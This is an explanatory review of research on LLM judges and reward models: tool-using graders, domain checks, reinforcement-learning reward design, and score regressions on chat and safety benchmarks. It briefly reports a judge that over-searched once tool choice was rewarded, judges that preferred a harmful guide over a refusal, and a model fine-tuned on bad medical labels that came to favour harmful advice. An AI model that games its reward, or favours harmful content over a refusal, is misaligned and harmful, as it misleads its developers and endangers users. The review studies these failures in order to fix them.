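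The tools made the most difference on APPS, a collection of programming problems. Graders had to choose between a reference solution and a failing program by GPT-4. The baseline graders picked the correct program 26% to 42% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Findeis and colleagues suggest that this may be due to self-enhancement bias, the tendency of LLM judges to favour text like their own. Running the code removed the preference for GPT-4's failing programs. With the ArenaHard prompt, accuracy rose by 34 points, the first 12 of which only brought the grader to chance.

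The mathematics test used 116 school-level word problems from GSM8k that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. Each wrong answer was paired with the reference answer. The agents beat some baselines but reached only about 56%, and the ArenaHard grader without tools did better than all of them.

One of these problems suggests why running code may not help. It asks how many years it will take before Carlos starts earning money on a lemon tree that costs $90 to plant and brings in $7.50 a year after costs. GPT-4o divided 90 by 7.5 and answered 12. The reference solution does the same division and then adds a year, because Carlos only breaks even in year 12. GPT-4o misread the question but divided correctly, so a program that repeats the division would find no error in either response.

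RewardMATH gave a clearer result. The researchers paired the correct solution to each of its 483 problems with one of nine wrong ones, chosen at random. The agent with tools got about 22 more verdicts right than the ArenaHard grader. The agent's scores come from a single run, so they don't show how much the result varies between runs.

### The loss on chat and safety

Agreement on the 1,554 out-of-domain pairs fell by less than 2 points for most baselines and by about 2 points at worst. It rose slightly with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

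This small drop reflects how rarely the tools ran as well as how they affected the verdicts. The agent returned to the baseline grader on 73.9% of the out-of-domain pairs, and on those pairs the verdict could not change. The whole regression therefore comes from the remaining 26.1%, or about 406 pairs. If s is the share of pairs on which tools ran and d is the change in agreement on those pairs, then

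overall change = s × d.

With s = 0.261 and an overall change of −2 points, the worst-affected grader's change where the tools ran, d, is about −7.7 points.

The overall regression would change with the mix of prompts. Suppose a company's chat service gets many questions about films, places and famous people, and the domain check activates a tool on half of them. If the loss on each activated pair stayed the same, agreement would fall by almost 4 points. The loss might be smaller, though, since a fact-checking tool could help with many of those questions. A developer can easily measure both s and d, which are more informative about a new set of prompts than the overall figure is.

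Findeis and colleagues also point out that the agent's overall value depends on what share of its pairs come from the target domains. The importance of a 2-point drop depends on that share and on how precisely the drop can be measured with 1,554 pairs.

### A larger loss on easy code

The researchers also tested three sets of pairs that are close to the target domains but much easier, so the baseline graders already did well on them. Two of the sets showed no harm. On 400 pairs of short factual answers from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the agents did slightly better than their baselines. On the mathematics pairs in RewardBench, the agents with simple baselines improved a lot, while the one based on ArenaHard hardly changed.

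On the simple programming problems in RewardBench, which come from a test called HumanEval, agreement fell by up to 9 points. The baseline graders using GPT-4-class models had scored above 97%. The code tool had raised agreement by more than 30 points on competition problems, but it made the grader worse on these easy ones, and the drop was larger than on chat and safety.

The domain check could not prevent this loss because it tests only whether running code might help, not whether the baseline grader needs help. Every HumanEval pair contains code, so the tool always seems suitable. A check that also accounted for the baseline's reliability on similar pairs might have left these verdicts unchanged. A developer who tested only the chat and safety sections would not have found the problem.

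Findeis and colleagues suggest that the interpreter may have added random errors to a nearly perfect grader. To cause a 9-point drop from 97%, those errors would have had to reverse nearly one verdict in ten.

The programming languages may have contributed too. OpenAI's code interpreter runs Python, but five of the six HumanEval subsets use other languages, such as Java and Rust. The LLM would have to translate those programs or judge them without running them, and a translation can easily fix or introduce a bug only a token or two long. The APPS solutions are in Python, so they would not have this problem. Separate results for each language would test this explanation.

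### Why tools ran where they did not help

The domain check rarely missed a pair from the target domains. The agent returned to the baseline on 0.2% of APPS pairs, 0.3% of hard GSM8k pairs and 2.2% of LongFact pairs. The check was much worse at leaving the tools out when they weren't needed, although some activations on chat pairs were probably reasonable, since chat responses can contain facts, sums or code.

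None of the questions is about whether the prompt is dangerous or whether a refusal would be right, which is a problem for safety pairs. In the tattoo-gun pair, the step-by-step guide contains plenty of claims that a web search could check, and the refusal contains hardly any. If the fact-checking tool suits only the guide, the coin toss means that half the time the final LLM sees the guide with its claims marked as correct and the refusal with no tool output. It might well prefer the guide for that reason. Findeis and colleagues saw failures of this kind, in which the agent checked facts on a prompt that called for a refusal and then chose the more factually correct response.

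They looked closely at 30 out-of-domain pairs on which the agent had used tools and disagreed with the label in at least one run. In 9 of them the agent had used an unsuitable tool. In 18 the baseline grader was wrong as well, and 6 of those 18 also involved an unsuitable tool on a safety prompt. If the 9 include these 6, as the description suggests, the cases divide like this:

| What happened | Cases |
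|---|---|
| Unsuitable tool, and the baseline was right | 3 |
| Unsuitable tool, and the baseline was wrong too | 6 |
| No unsuitable tool, but the baseline was wrong too | 12 |
| Other problems | 9 |

Only pairs that the baseline got right can count towards a regression, which leaves at most 12 of the 30. An unsuitable tool explains 3 of those, and the other 9 had various causes that did not fit a simple category. Thirty cases are too few for reliable percentages, but they suggest that choosing tools better would remove only part of the regression. The rest may come from errors in the tool output or from the different prompt in the final step.

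The sample also contains only failures. The tools presumably corrected some of the baseline's mistakes on other pairs, so the sample cannot show how the gains compare with the losses.

### Narrower domains and a safety tool

Findeis and colleagues advise developers to keep each tool's domain narrow, so that the tool runs only where they are confident it helps. Otherwise, each added tool could cause a regression elsewhere. A narrower domain will also exclude some pairs where the tool would have helped. But the current check let almost every target pair through, so there is probably room to tighten it, for instance by requiring a higher confidence rating before a web search.

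Findeis adds that developers can remove a tool if they know it does not help with a certain kind of task. A company that grades only customer-service chats does not need a code tool, and if the tool is removed, the domain check cannot turn it on by mistake. This advice is harder to apply to a general-purpose grader, which receives all kinds of prompts without labels.

For the safety failures, the researchers propose adding a tool that would flag potentially harmful prompts and indicate that a refusal is probably the better response. It could be a small classifier or an extra prompt that tells an LLM to look for safety problems. They expect it to apply to the Safety pairs. It might also have helped in the six inspected cases where the baseline was wrong too, which returning to the baseline would not have fixed.

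Such a tool would need testing on the harmless prompts in the Safety section, because one that reacted to words such as "kill" would push the grader towards refusals there.

Choosing tools based on the prompt rather than on each response may also help. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) describes RewardAgent, a grader in which an LLM reads the user's instruction and selects the checks that the instruction requires. One check compares the facts in the two responses, and another runs a short program to test requirements such as a length limit. Because the LLM chooses once per prompt, both responses get the same checks and no coin toss is needed. In the tattoo-gun example, the LLM would read the dangerous request before any checkable claims, though it would still need an instruction to treat the danger as important.

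The agent in *RLAR* (2026) can write a program to verify answers in mathematics or coding, and it can search a public repository for a suitable reward model for tasks that depend on creativity or values. Findeis and colleagues' system always falls back on the same baseline grader, whereas RLAR can choose a different specialist grader for each kind of task. That could improve results outside the target domains, but a poor choice can also worsen the grading of chat prompts that a fixed baseline would have handled well.

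### GPT-4o with tools but no domain check

To find out whether the steps around the tools mattered, Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o direct access to web search and the code interpreter through OpenAI's standard interface. This setup made tool use optional and had no domain check, no special instructions for each tool and no separate final decision. They tested it with the simple prompt and the ArenaHard prompt on LongFact, hard GSM8k, APPS and the out-of-domain pairs.

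Agreement on each of the four sets was about the same with the tools as without them, or worse. With the ArenaHard prompt, GPT-4o also often ignored the required answer format, so the researchers could not extract a verdict. This happened most on LongFact and on the out-of-domain pairs. Tool access thus caused a different kind of regression on chat and safety, where the grader failed to give usable answers on pairs it had previously judged.

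The experiment removed several parts at once, so it supports the whole design rather than the domain check alone. To isolate the check, the researchers would have had to run the tools on every pair while keeping the tool instructions and the final decision. Their early prototypes offer some further support, since they left more decisions to the LLM, particularly in the domain check, and were much less reliable.

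A later experiment on question answering shows that tools can do harm even when a model does not use them. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 easy questions, first without a tool and then with a related but unnecessary one. For example, they asked for the capital of Australia while offering a tool for looking up data about places. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% without a tool to 63.5% with one.

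The effect varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. It correctly identified an anemometer, which measures wind speed, when it had no tool, but replied that it could only provide weather information when a weather tool was available. Grok 4.1 Fast went from 99.6% to 100%, and GPT-OSS 20B lost only about a point. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope brought Flash-Lite back to 64.4%.

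Paturi and colleagues tested models that answer questions, and a grader that chooses between two responses may behave differently. But their results suggest that the domain check has an advantage besides choosing the right tool. When Findeis and colleagues' agent falls back to the baseline grader, that grader gets its usual prompt with no tools attached, so the mere presence of tools cannot affect the verdict. Attaching tools to a judge and telling it to use them only when necessary does not provide this protection.

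### Newer models

GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were typical choices for a judge in 2024, but much stronger models are available now. Findeis's thesis, published in August 2026, repeats the results without rerunning the tests on newer models. The 2-point regression therefore describes older graders, and there are reasons to expect either a smaller or a larger one today.

The kinds of tools used have changed less. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (November 2026) examines 34 judges with tools and finds that code execution and search are the most common tools. Tools still improve newer judges on suitable tasks. *AJ-Bench* (2026) compares judges with and without tools when they assess the work of AI agents in web search, file and database tasks, and office software. With the same underlying model, tools raised the score by about 13 points on average. The benchmark has no chat or safety section,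 so it does not show how tools affect the same judges elsewhere.

A stronger baseline leaves fewer errors for the tools to correct. If a newer model already spots most factual errors and bugs, more of its work will resemble the HumanEval pairs, where the baseline was nearly perfect and the tool mainly added mistakes. But better models should make fewer mistakes when they write tests or read search results. Only a new before-and-after test could show which effect is larger.

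Newer models still misjudge when to use a tool. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compares when models call a tool with when the tool improves their answers. GPT-5.5 called tools it did not need and failed to call ones it did. Several models used a calculator on nearly every problem in a set of artificial arithmetic questions, including problems they could solve without it and on which it made the result worse.

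Telling a model to be more selective is only a partial remedy. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 18 environments, some with tasks that required a tool and some with tasks that did not. Prompts that discouraged unnecessary calls also suppressed necessary ones. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals, worked better. It reduced tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7%. This suggests that a domain check based only on stricter wording may lose some of the gains in the target domain, and that a separate classifier could be worth trying.

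Findeis and colleagues prompt all their graders to use tools and don't change the graders' weights. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead trains a judge to run code as part of its reasoning.

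## Training a judge to decide when to run code

Researchers can train the judge itself to decide when running code would help, instead of designing a separate domain check. Xu, Chen and colleagues at Google and Emory University did this with TIR-Judge (TIR stands for tool-integrated reasoning), described in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised in 2026).

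Training changes the judge's weights, so it could get worse on chat and safety pairs even when it runs no code on them. In the published results, agreement on safety mostly rose after training, and agreement on ordinary chat pairs in RewardBench changed by no more than 2 points. Only agreement on the tricky pairs in the Chat Hard section fell consistently.

### How the judge learns from its verdicts

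One test prompt asks for a letter to a friend, all in capitals, in which the letter O appears at least 40 times. Qwen3-8B, one of the two models that Xu and colleagues started from, tried counting sentence by sentence and found 23 Os in the first response and 20 in the second. It then chose the second because it supposedly had more. TIR-Judge wrote a few lines of Python, which counted 58 and 60 Os and found lower-case letters in the second response. It correctly picked the first.

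During training, the judge makes eight attempts at each example. It can alternate between reasoning, writing code and reading the output before it gives a verdict. Each attempt earns a reward, and the training algorithm makes the better attempts more likely. The reward is

R = Rc × (0.1 + 0.9 × C).

Rc is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. C is 1 if all the code in the attempt runs without errors, the judge runs code at most three times, and the verdict is in the prescribed form. Otherwise, C is 0.

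In the letter example, the verdict was right and the code ran, so R = 1 × (0.1 + 0.9) = 1. If the code had crashed and the judge had still picked the first response, the reward would have been 0.1. If the verdict is wrong, the reward is 0 regardless of the code.

Tying the tool reward to a correct verdict helps keep a judge from overusing its tools. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenReward*, trained a judge to search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature. The judge began to search far too much when they rewarded the right choice of search tool even if the verdict was wrong. When they rewarded only the verdict, it avoided searching and its agreement fell.

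### A reward for not using tools

For safety and general helpfulness prompts, Xu and colleagues also required the judge to answer without running code to meet the format condition. A correct verdict that relied on code therefore earns a reward of 0.1 instead of 1.

This is a stronger deterrent than it may seem, because the algorithm compares each attempt with the others in its group. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the eight attempts at a chat example turn out like this:

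| Attempts | Verdict | Code | Reward | Relative to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Right | No | 1 | +1.00 |
| 2 | Right | Yes | 0.1 | −0.89 |
| 2 | Wrong | Either | 0 | −1.10 |

Training discourages the correct verdicts that used code almost as strongly as the wrong ones. But the rule can still encourage tool use. If the only correct attempt had used code, its reward of 0.1 would have been above the group's average, and training would have made that attempt more likely.

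The rule assumes that helpfulness prompts need no computation, which is usually but not always true. For example, one prompt in RewardBench's Chat section asks how often certain words occur in a paragraph. A judge that has learned not to use tools for conversational prompts may miscount them.

At test time, the judge has to recognise for itself which kind of prompt it has received. Models may already contain much of the information they need to do this. The probe that Sun and colleagues tested on agents predicted whether a task required a tool, scoring 0.89 to 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did much better than the models' own written reasoning about the question. Training a judge may therefore partly involve getting it to act on information it already has.

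The prompts may also partly explain when the judge runs code. The TIR-Judge appendix has one set of prompts that gives the judge the option of using Python and another that doesn't mention it. Only the second set asks whether a response is correct "while being harmless". The appendix does not specify which set was used for which test. If the researchers used the second set for the chat and safety pairs, they had already decided for the judge whether to run code, and the results would not show how well it decides when prompts haven't been sorted in advance.

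### Training data and two versions

TIR-Judge's training set has 26,361 examples. About 81% concern mathematics, code, other reasoning or precise instructions, while 4,000 concern general helpfulness and 1,000 concern safety. The training data therefore includes chat and safety, even though the code tool isn't expected to improve judging in those domains. TIR-Judge's results come from training on both tool use and ordinary judging, and a judge trained on code alone might do worse.

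Xu and colleagues trained two versions of the judge, each at 4 and 8 billion parameters. They first trained TIR-Judge-Distill to imitate about 10,000 successful judgements by a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash with code execution, and then applied reinforcement learning. They trained TIR-Judge-Zero without a stronger model's judgements. After a first round of reinforcement learning, they collected the model's own correct, error-free attempts, preferring those that were short or used few tool calls. They then trained the original model to imitate these attempts and repeated the reinforcement learning.

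### What tools did to untrained judges

Xu and colleagues also gave code execution to judges they had not trained to use it. The table shows percentage agreement without and with the tool when the judge reads both responses together.

| Test | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness, answers that can be checked | 74.8 → 78.0 | 65.5 → 65.7 | 60.4 → 60.8 |
| IFBench, following instructions | 69.3 → 68.5 | 61.3 → 52.5 | 62.2 → 59.2 |
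| CodeJudgeBench, programming | 66.5 → 66.3 | 60.8 → 54.9 | 34.5 → 29.2 |
| RewardBench | 93.4 → 90.1 | 87.0 → 86.2 | 86.0 → 85.2 |
| RM-Bench | 81.9 → 80.9 | 77.9 → 77.3 | 75.3 → 75.7 |

The largest losses were on instruction following and programming, where running code ought to help. Qwen3-8B lost almost 9 points on IFBench and 6 on CodeJudgeBench, but less than 1 on RewardBench. A domain check that tested only for code or checkable instructions would not have prevented most of these losses, just as one did not prevent the losses on easy programming problems in the experiments by Findeis and colleagues.

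Gemini's loss on RewardBench also extended beyond chat. Its score fell by 4.1 points on Chat, 3.6 on Chat Hard and 3.9 on Reasoning, but only 1.0 on Safety. Its RM-Bench loss may be larger than the table shows, because the four domain scores published for Gemini with tools average 78.6%, not 80.9%.

Xu and colleagues attribute Gemini's declines to a limit on tool calls. The model sometimes kept calling the tool until it hit the limit and never gave a verdict. If missing verdicts counted as errors, failing this way on about 3.5% of RewardBench pairs would be enough to lower its score by 3.3 points. A higher limit or a forced final answer might recover much of that loss without training.

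### Chat and safety after training

After training, the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Zero scored 89.1% on RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for the untrained Qwen3-8B without tools. The scores for individual sections are more mixed. In the table, "RB" stands for RewardBench and "RM" for RM-Bench.

| Judge | RB Chat | RB Chat Hard | RB Safety | RB Reasoning | RM Chat | RM Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
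| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 93.0 | 80.2 | 80.1 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 77.1 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 4B | 94.4 | 79.8 | 78.2 | 94.4 | 77.3 | 87.3 |
| TIR-Judge-Distill 4B | 95.0 | 75.2 | 88.9 | 91.6 | 71.6 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 94.1 | 79.0 | 85.8 | 89.2 | 78.6 | 88.6 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 94.7 | 77.4 | 88.8 | 95.7 | 80.1 | 93.9 |
| TIR-Judge-Distill 8B | 92.2 | 75.6 | 89.0 | 94.8 | 78.6 | 93.5 |

All four trained judges scored lower on Chat Hard than the model they started from. The losses range from 0.4 to 5.0 points (about 2 to 23 of the 456 pairs), and both Distill versions lost more than the Zero versions. The choice of helpfulness data may be one reason. Xu and colleagues kept only pairs in which people had called one response clearly better, which may have left few examples of fluent answers that miss the point.

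Weighting the Chat, Chat Hard and Safety scores by number of pairs gives a rough comparison with the 1,554-pair test that Findeis and colleagues used. On this weighted average, TIR-Judge-Zero gained about 1.1 points at the larger size and lost about 0.7 at the smaller. The Distill versions gained 0.1 and 3.2 points. Gemini, given a tool without training to use it, lost about 2.5 points. So training a judge to use tools does not necessarily cause a larger overall regression than adding tools behind a domain check, at least when the training data includes chat and safety examples.

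The smaller TIR-Judge-Zero lost 1.9 points on RewardBench's Safety section, or about 14 pairs, but gained 10.2 points on safety in RM-Bench. Both tests mix harmful and harmless prompts in similar proportions, so the loss on RewardBench is weak evidence that the judge became worse at safety in general.

The RewardBench 2 results don't show whether training made the smaller TIR-Judge-Zero worse on Safety prompts, because Xu and colleagues do not report a score for the untrained Qwen3-4B on them. The smaller judge scored 62.9% and the larger one 82.7%, but that compares two different models rather than one model before and after training. Training caused a large regression if the untrained Qwen3-4B would have scored 75%, but helped if it would have scored 55%.

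The older RewardBench score of 80.1% can't replace the missing baseline either, because the refusal has to beat three compliant answers here instead of one. A judge that preferred the refusal to any single compliant answer 86% of the time would score only about 63% if the comparisons were independent.

The smaller TIR-Judge-Distill scored higher on the same prompts, at 73.1%. Xu and colleagues recommend learning from a teacher when the starting model lacks an ability such as safety judgement. Their results at this size fit that advice, although the same version had the largest drop on Chat Hard.

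### Two controls

Xu and colleagues tested whether the mix of training data mattered by training versions of TIR-Judge-Zero on chat alone and on reasoning alone. Both transferred poorly to other kinds of tasks, and the combined data worked better. The researchers attribute this mainly to the narrower sets having too few prompts that called for tools. That makes sense for chat but is less convincing for reasoning, where code is often useful. A judge trained only on reasoning may have transferred poorly because it had no practice judging conversation.

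The second control, a text-only judge trained on the same examples without code execution, separates the effect of the tool from that of the training data. The judge with tools did better on reasoning and precise instructions, while the text-only judge did slightly better on chat and safety in RM-Bench.

The larger TIR-Judge-Zero improved on the untrained Qwen3-8B by 1.5 points on chat and 5.3 on safety, so adding the tool did not necessarily cause a regression. The control suggests that training on the same data without the tool could have improved both scores slightly more. A developer who mainly grades conversations might therefore prefer the text-only judge.

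### J1, a judge that reasons without tools

J1, the judge built by Whitehouse and colleagues, also learns by reinforcement learning but never runs code. Of its 22,000 training pairs, 17,000 are based on chat prompts, most of which have no checkable answer, and 5,000 are based on mathematics problems. Because the researchers constructed the labels, they could reward correct verdicts on both kinds of pair. The table gives percentage agreement on RewardBench.

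| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 92.7 | 46.1 | 64.4 | 74.7 |
| J1-Llama-8B | 92.9 | 80.3 | 85.6 | 83.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained | 96.9 | 77.4 | 77.6 | 89.6 |
| J1-Llama-70B | 96.1 | 90.1 | 91.9 | 94.9 |

The only score that fell was the larger model's on Chat, by 0.8 points, or about three pairs. On Chat Hard, where every TIR-Judge's score fell, the smaller J1's score rose by 34 points. This is probably partly because J1's chat pairs, which include answers to distorted requests, resemble many Chat Hard pairs. Chat Hard is therefore close to a target domain for J1. The researchers also used overall RewardBench agreement to select their final models, so these scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

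The published experiments do not show whether the mathematics pairs helped or hurt J1's judgement of conversation. Whitehouse and colleagues varied the rewards, the prompts, the order of the responses and settings of the training algorithm, but they did not train separate judges on the two kinds of pairs.

One of their experiments does bear on regressions. It removed the algorithm's usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Without the penalty, the smaller J1 scored 69.8% instead of 73.4% on RM-Bench and 84.9% instead of 85.7% on RewardBench. PPE Correctness hardly changed (59.4% against 59.2%), so a developer who tested only on that benchmark would have seen no reason to keep the penalty.

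The training method can matter as much as the data. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge, learned from the same pairs by a different method, direct preference optimisation. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored about 7 points below J1 on Chat (85.5%) but almost 4 points above it on Chat Hard (84.0%).

### Other judges that use tools

Few of the newer judges allow the same before-and-after comparison. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to check mathematical solutions with Python, working forwards from the problem and backwards from the answer. It chose among 128 candidate solutions to each problem in the MATH500 test and picked a correct one 79.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a Qwen3-4B judge that reasoned only in text. The main results cover four mathematics tests, with no chat or safety scores.

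Hu and colleagues tested their search-based judge outside its training domains. It scored 77.7% on RewardBench, but they don't report the untrained model's score or results by section. The Safety scores on RewardBench 2 have the same gap. Their judge's 27,000 training pairs consist of questions that need outside evidence, so it had little chance to learn when searching was unnecessary.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) collects or reproduces scores by domain for five judges that carry out explicit checks and three that reason only in text. It finds no consistent advantage for the judges that carry out checks, but one of its entries for TIR-Judge appears to be wrong. The survey lists the 8-billion-parameter version at 66.7% on JudgeBench, a test of difficult factual and reasoning pairs. The domain scores in that entry are identical to those of the smaller TIR-Judge-Distill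 when that model rates one response at a time. The original result for the larger TIR-Judge-Zero, reading both responses together, is 72.0%, which would put it ahead of all three text-only judges instead of slightly behind two of them.

The survey also contains a possible example of a severe regression. VerifiAgent directs a general model to check a solution's logic and then choose a suitable tool. You and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-8B on RM-Bench and measured 80.0% on mathematics, 41.3% on chat and 74.5% on safety. When Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rate responses one at a time without tools, it scored 74.7%, 64.1% and 81.7%. If the two sets of results are comparable, VerifiAgent would have gained 5 points on mathematics but lost 23 on chat and 7 on safety.

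The two teams may have used different prompts and scoring rules, which could explain part of the difference. Xu and colleagues gave half credit when both responses received the same rating. If VerifiAgent often accepted both responses and the other team counted ties as errors, its chat score could fall below 50% even if it didn't prefer false answers. Scoring both judges by the same rule would show whether the treatment of ties explains the difference.

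## Tuning a grader to one domain and testing it on the others

A developer can also specialise a grader without tools, by writing instructions for one domain or training it on examples from that domain. Experiments with these methods have had very different results. Training one reward model only on code also improved its judgments of chat and mathematics. Training another on 1,000 medical examples with deliberately bad labels made it prefer harmful advice about careers, law and home repairs.

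### Safety instructions and the score on reasoning

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, built a grader from two ordinary language models, one better aligned with human preferences than the other. (They are not the team behind TIR-Judge.) The score of a response is

score = log [P_strong(response | prompt) / P_weak(response | prompt)].

A response scores well if the stronger model is much more likely to write it than the weaker one. If the stronger model is four times as likely to write it, the score is log 4, or about 1.4.

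The researchers specialised this grader without changing any weights, by putting the same instructions before the prompt for both models. They started with a neutral sentence, "You are a helpful AI assistant", and added safety guidelines one at a time. The table shows percentage agreement on RewardBench.

| Instructions | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.4 | 73.8 |
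| Neutral sentence | 91.1 | 60.8 | 83.5 | 87.8 |
| + answer constructive questions | 93.8 | 56.8 | 83.9 | 81.2 |
| + recognise jokes and fiction | 94.7 | 57.7 | 89.3 | 82.6 |
| + refuse harmful requests | 93.0 | 60.1 | 90.2 | 82.4 |
| + respond with empathy | 91.1 | 59.2 | 91.6 | 77.6 |
| + ask about unclear questions | 89.4 | 55.9 | 87.8 | 74.9 |

The researchers chose the version with four guidelines, which had the best Safety score. Whether it caused a regression on Reasoning depends on the baseline. Compared with no instructions, it raised Safety by 9.2 points and Reasoning by 3.8. Compared with the neutral sentence, it raised Safety by 8.1 points but lowered Reasoning by 10.2. The second comparison is better for judging the guidelines themselves, because it excludes the large and unexplained benefit of having any instruction. But a developer who added the whole prompt to a grader that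 had no instructions would see no loss on Reasoning.

The fall of 10.2 points may also be an overestimate. The four section scores for the neutral sentence average 80.8, while the published overall score is 80.1, so one of the figures is probably wrong. If the mistake is in the Reasoning score, the correct value would be 85.0 and the fall would be 7.4 points.

Safety judgement sometimes improved without reasoning getting worse. The guideline about jokes and fiction raised Safety by 5.4 points, perhaps because a third of that section consists of innocent prompts with alarming words. Reasoning also rose slightly. The guideline about constructive questions barely changed Safety, but Reasoning fell by 6.6 points.

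Adding a worked example to the four guidelines brought Reasoning back to 87.7% and kept Safety at 91.0%. The published template for such examples also includes a request for "a relevant, correct, and logical answer", which may have contributed to these results. Chat fell to 88.3%, 14 fewer correct pairs than with no instructions.

Instructions for code and mathematics also helped outside their target domain. Combined with their own worked examples, they raised Reasoning from 73.8% to 89.7% and Safety from 82.4% to 89.9%, while Chat and Chat Hard each fell by less than a point. The neutral sentence alone raised Safety by only 1.1 points, so most of the Safety gain must have come from something else in the prompt.

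Xu and colleagues also tried a version with only one language model, which scored a response by how much the safety instructions raised its probability. This grader reached 82.3% on Safety but only 50% to 58% on the other sections, close to guessing. The safety instructions therefore carried little information about quality on those sections, and in the full grader that information came mostly from the difference between the two models.

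In another version, a separate language model sorted the prompts by domain and chose the instructions for each one, which gave an average of 82.6% over the four sections. Using the instructions for difficult chat throughout gave 83.5%, so sorting by domain did not beat using one well-chosen set of instructions for every prompt. The researchers compared all these instructions on RewardBench itself, so the best scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

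### Early judges and the "task-specific classifier"

Training changes a grader more deeply than a prompt does. Much of the early evidence that training narrows what a judge does well comes from *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, which compared four fine-tuned judges with 7 to 13 billion parameters. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two responses, Prometheus to rate one response at a time, and Auto-J to do both. The researchers tested each judge on the others' tests. The first three columns of the table show percentage agreement, and the last shows the correlation with reference ratings, where 1 is perfect.

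| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

On its own test, Prometheus beat GPT-4, but it did very badly on the other three. Much of the poor performance came from the form of the question. When the researchers had Prometheus rate each response separately and then compared the ratings, its agreement on JudgeLM's test rose from 24.6% to 54.2%. Auto-J, another fine-tuned judge, beat PandaLM by 3 points on PandaLM's own test.

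The claim that such a judge is really a "task-specific classifier" rests on a further experiment. The researchers trained one copy of an LLM to write its verdicts, and trained a second copy and DeBERTa, a small text classifier, to output only a category. On JudgeLM's test, the three scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% respectively, and their verdicts were much more similar to one another's than to GPT-4's. If a small classifier can match the LLM, the LLM is probably not using much of its general ability. On Auto-J's test, however, DeBERTa scored only 31.7%, against 47.6% for the LLM that wrote its verdicts, so the argument does not hold for every kind of judging.

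The researchers also concluded that fine-tuned judges had stopped following new instructions. JudgeLM and PandaLM, for example, kept to their usual output format even when prompted to explain their reasoning first. But Auto-J's agreement on a safety test rose from 71.8% to 86.9% when it was prompted to judge safety, so it could still follow some new instructions.

None of these figures measures a regression, because the study gives no scores for the models before fine-tuning. GPT-4 was a much stronger model to begin with, and the untrained 7-billion-parameter models might have done even worse on the unfamiliar tests. The four judges also scored below 50% on every adversarial subset of LLMBar, which supplies most of RewardBench's Chat Hard section. Fine-tuning doesn't always lead to such low scores, since training later raised the smaller J1 judge's Chat Hard score by 34 points.

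### New questions within the same domain

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested judges before and after training. They used mathematics problems and a separate set of multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same language model. Half of the tests reused questions from the training data with new answers, and the other half used new questions. A judge got credit only if it chose the correct answer with the pair shown in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%.

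One of the best judges, based on Mistral-24B and trained on mathematics, got worse on new questions but improved greatly overall. The figures are in per cent.

| Mistral-24B | Familiar questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7 | 38.0 |
| After training | 81.3 | 71.1 |

The trained judge scored 10 points lower on new questions than on familiar ones, but 33 points higher on new questions than before training, so the gap is not a regression. On every set of test pairs in the study, every trained judge scored more than 5 points above its untrained version.

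A smaller gap does not necessarily mean a better judge. Mistral-24B, when trained only to imitate correct judgements, had a gap of 2.4 points but scored only 50.1% on familiar questions and 47.7% on new ones.

Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern with answers from newer language models. After training on older models' answers, the Mistral-24B judge scored 71.4% on such answers and 65.2% on answers from newer, stronger models. Training on the newer models' answers instead raised its score on those answers to 71.1%, compared with 38.0% for the untrained judge.

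These judges were not tested on chat or safety pairs, so the study cannot show whether training made them worse at either. It does show how a developer can overestimate the benefit of specialising. Training seemed to add almost 44 points in the target domain on familiar questions, compared with 33 on new ones. The figure for new questions is the better one to weigh against a loss elsewhere.

### A reward model that learned from code and improved on chat

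*CodeScaler* provides the best evidence that tuning a grader to one domain can improve it on others. It further trains Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general reward model, on 52,574 pairs of programs, so the table compares RM-Bench results before and after that training. The table also includes two smaller versions, each next to the Skywork model of the same size.

| Parameters | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety |
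|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 69.6 → 74.4 | 71.4 → 74.7 | 72.3 → 73.1 | 92.9 → 93.1 |
| 4 billion | 78.2 → 80.4 | 73.6 → 79.0 | 74.4 → 76.3 | 95.7 → 95.8 |
| 8 billion | 80.6 → 83.0 | 75.0 → 79.9 | 73.6 → 76.9 | 96.5 → 96.4 |

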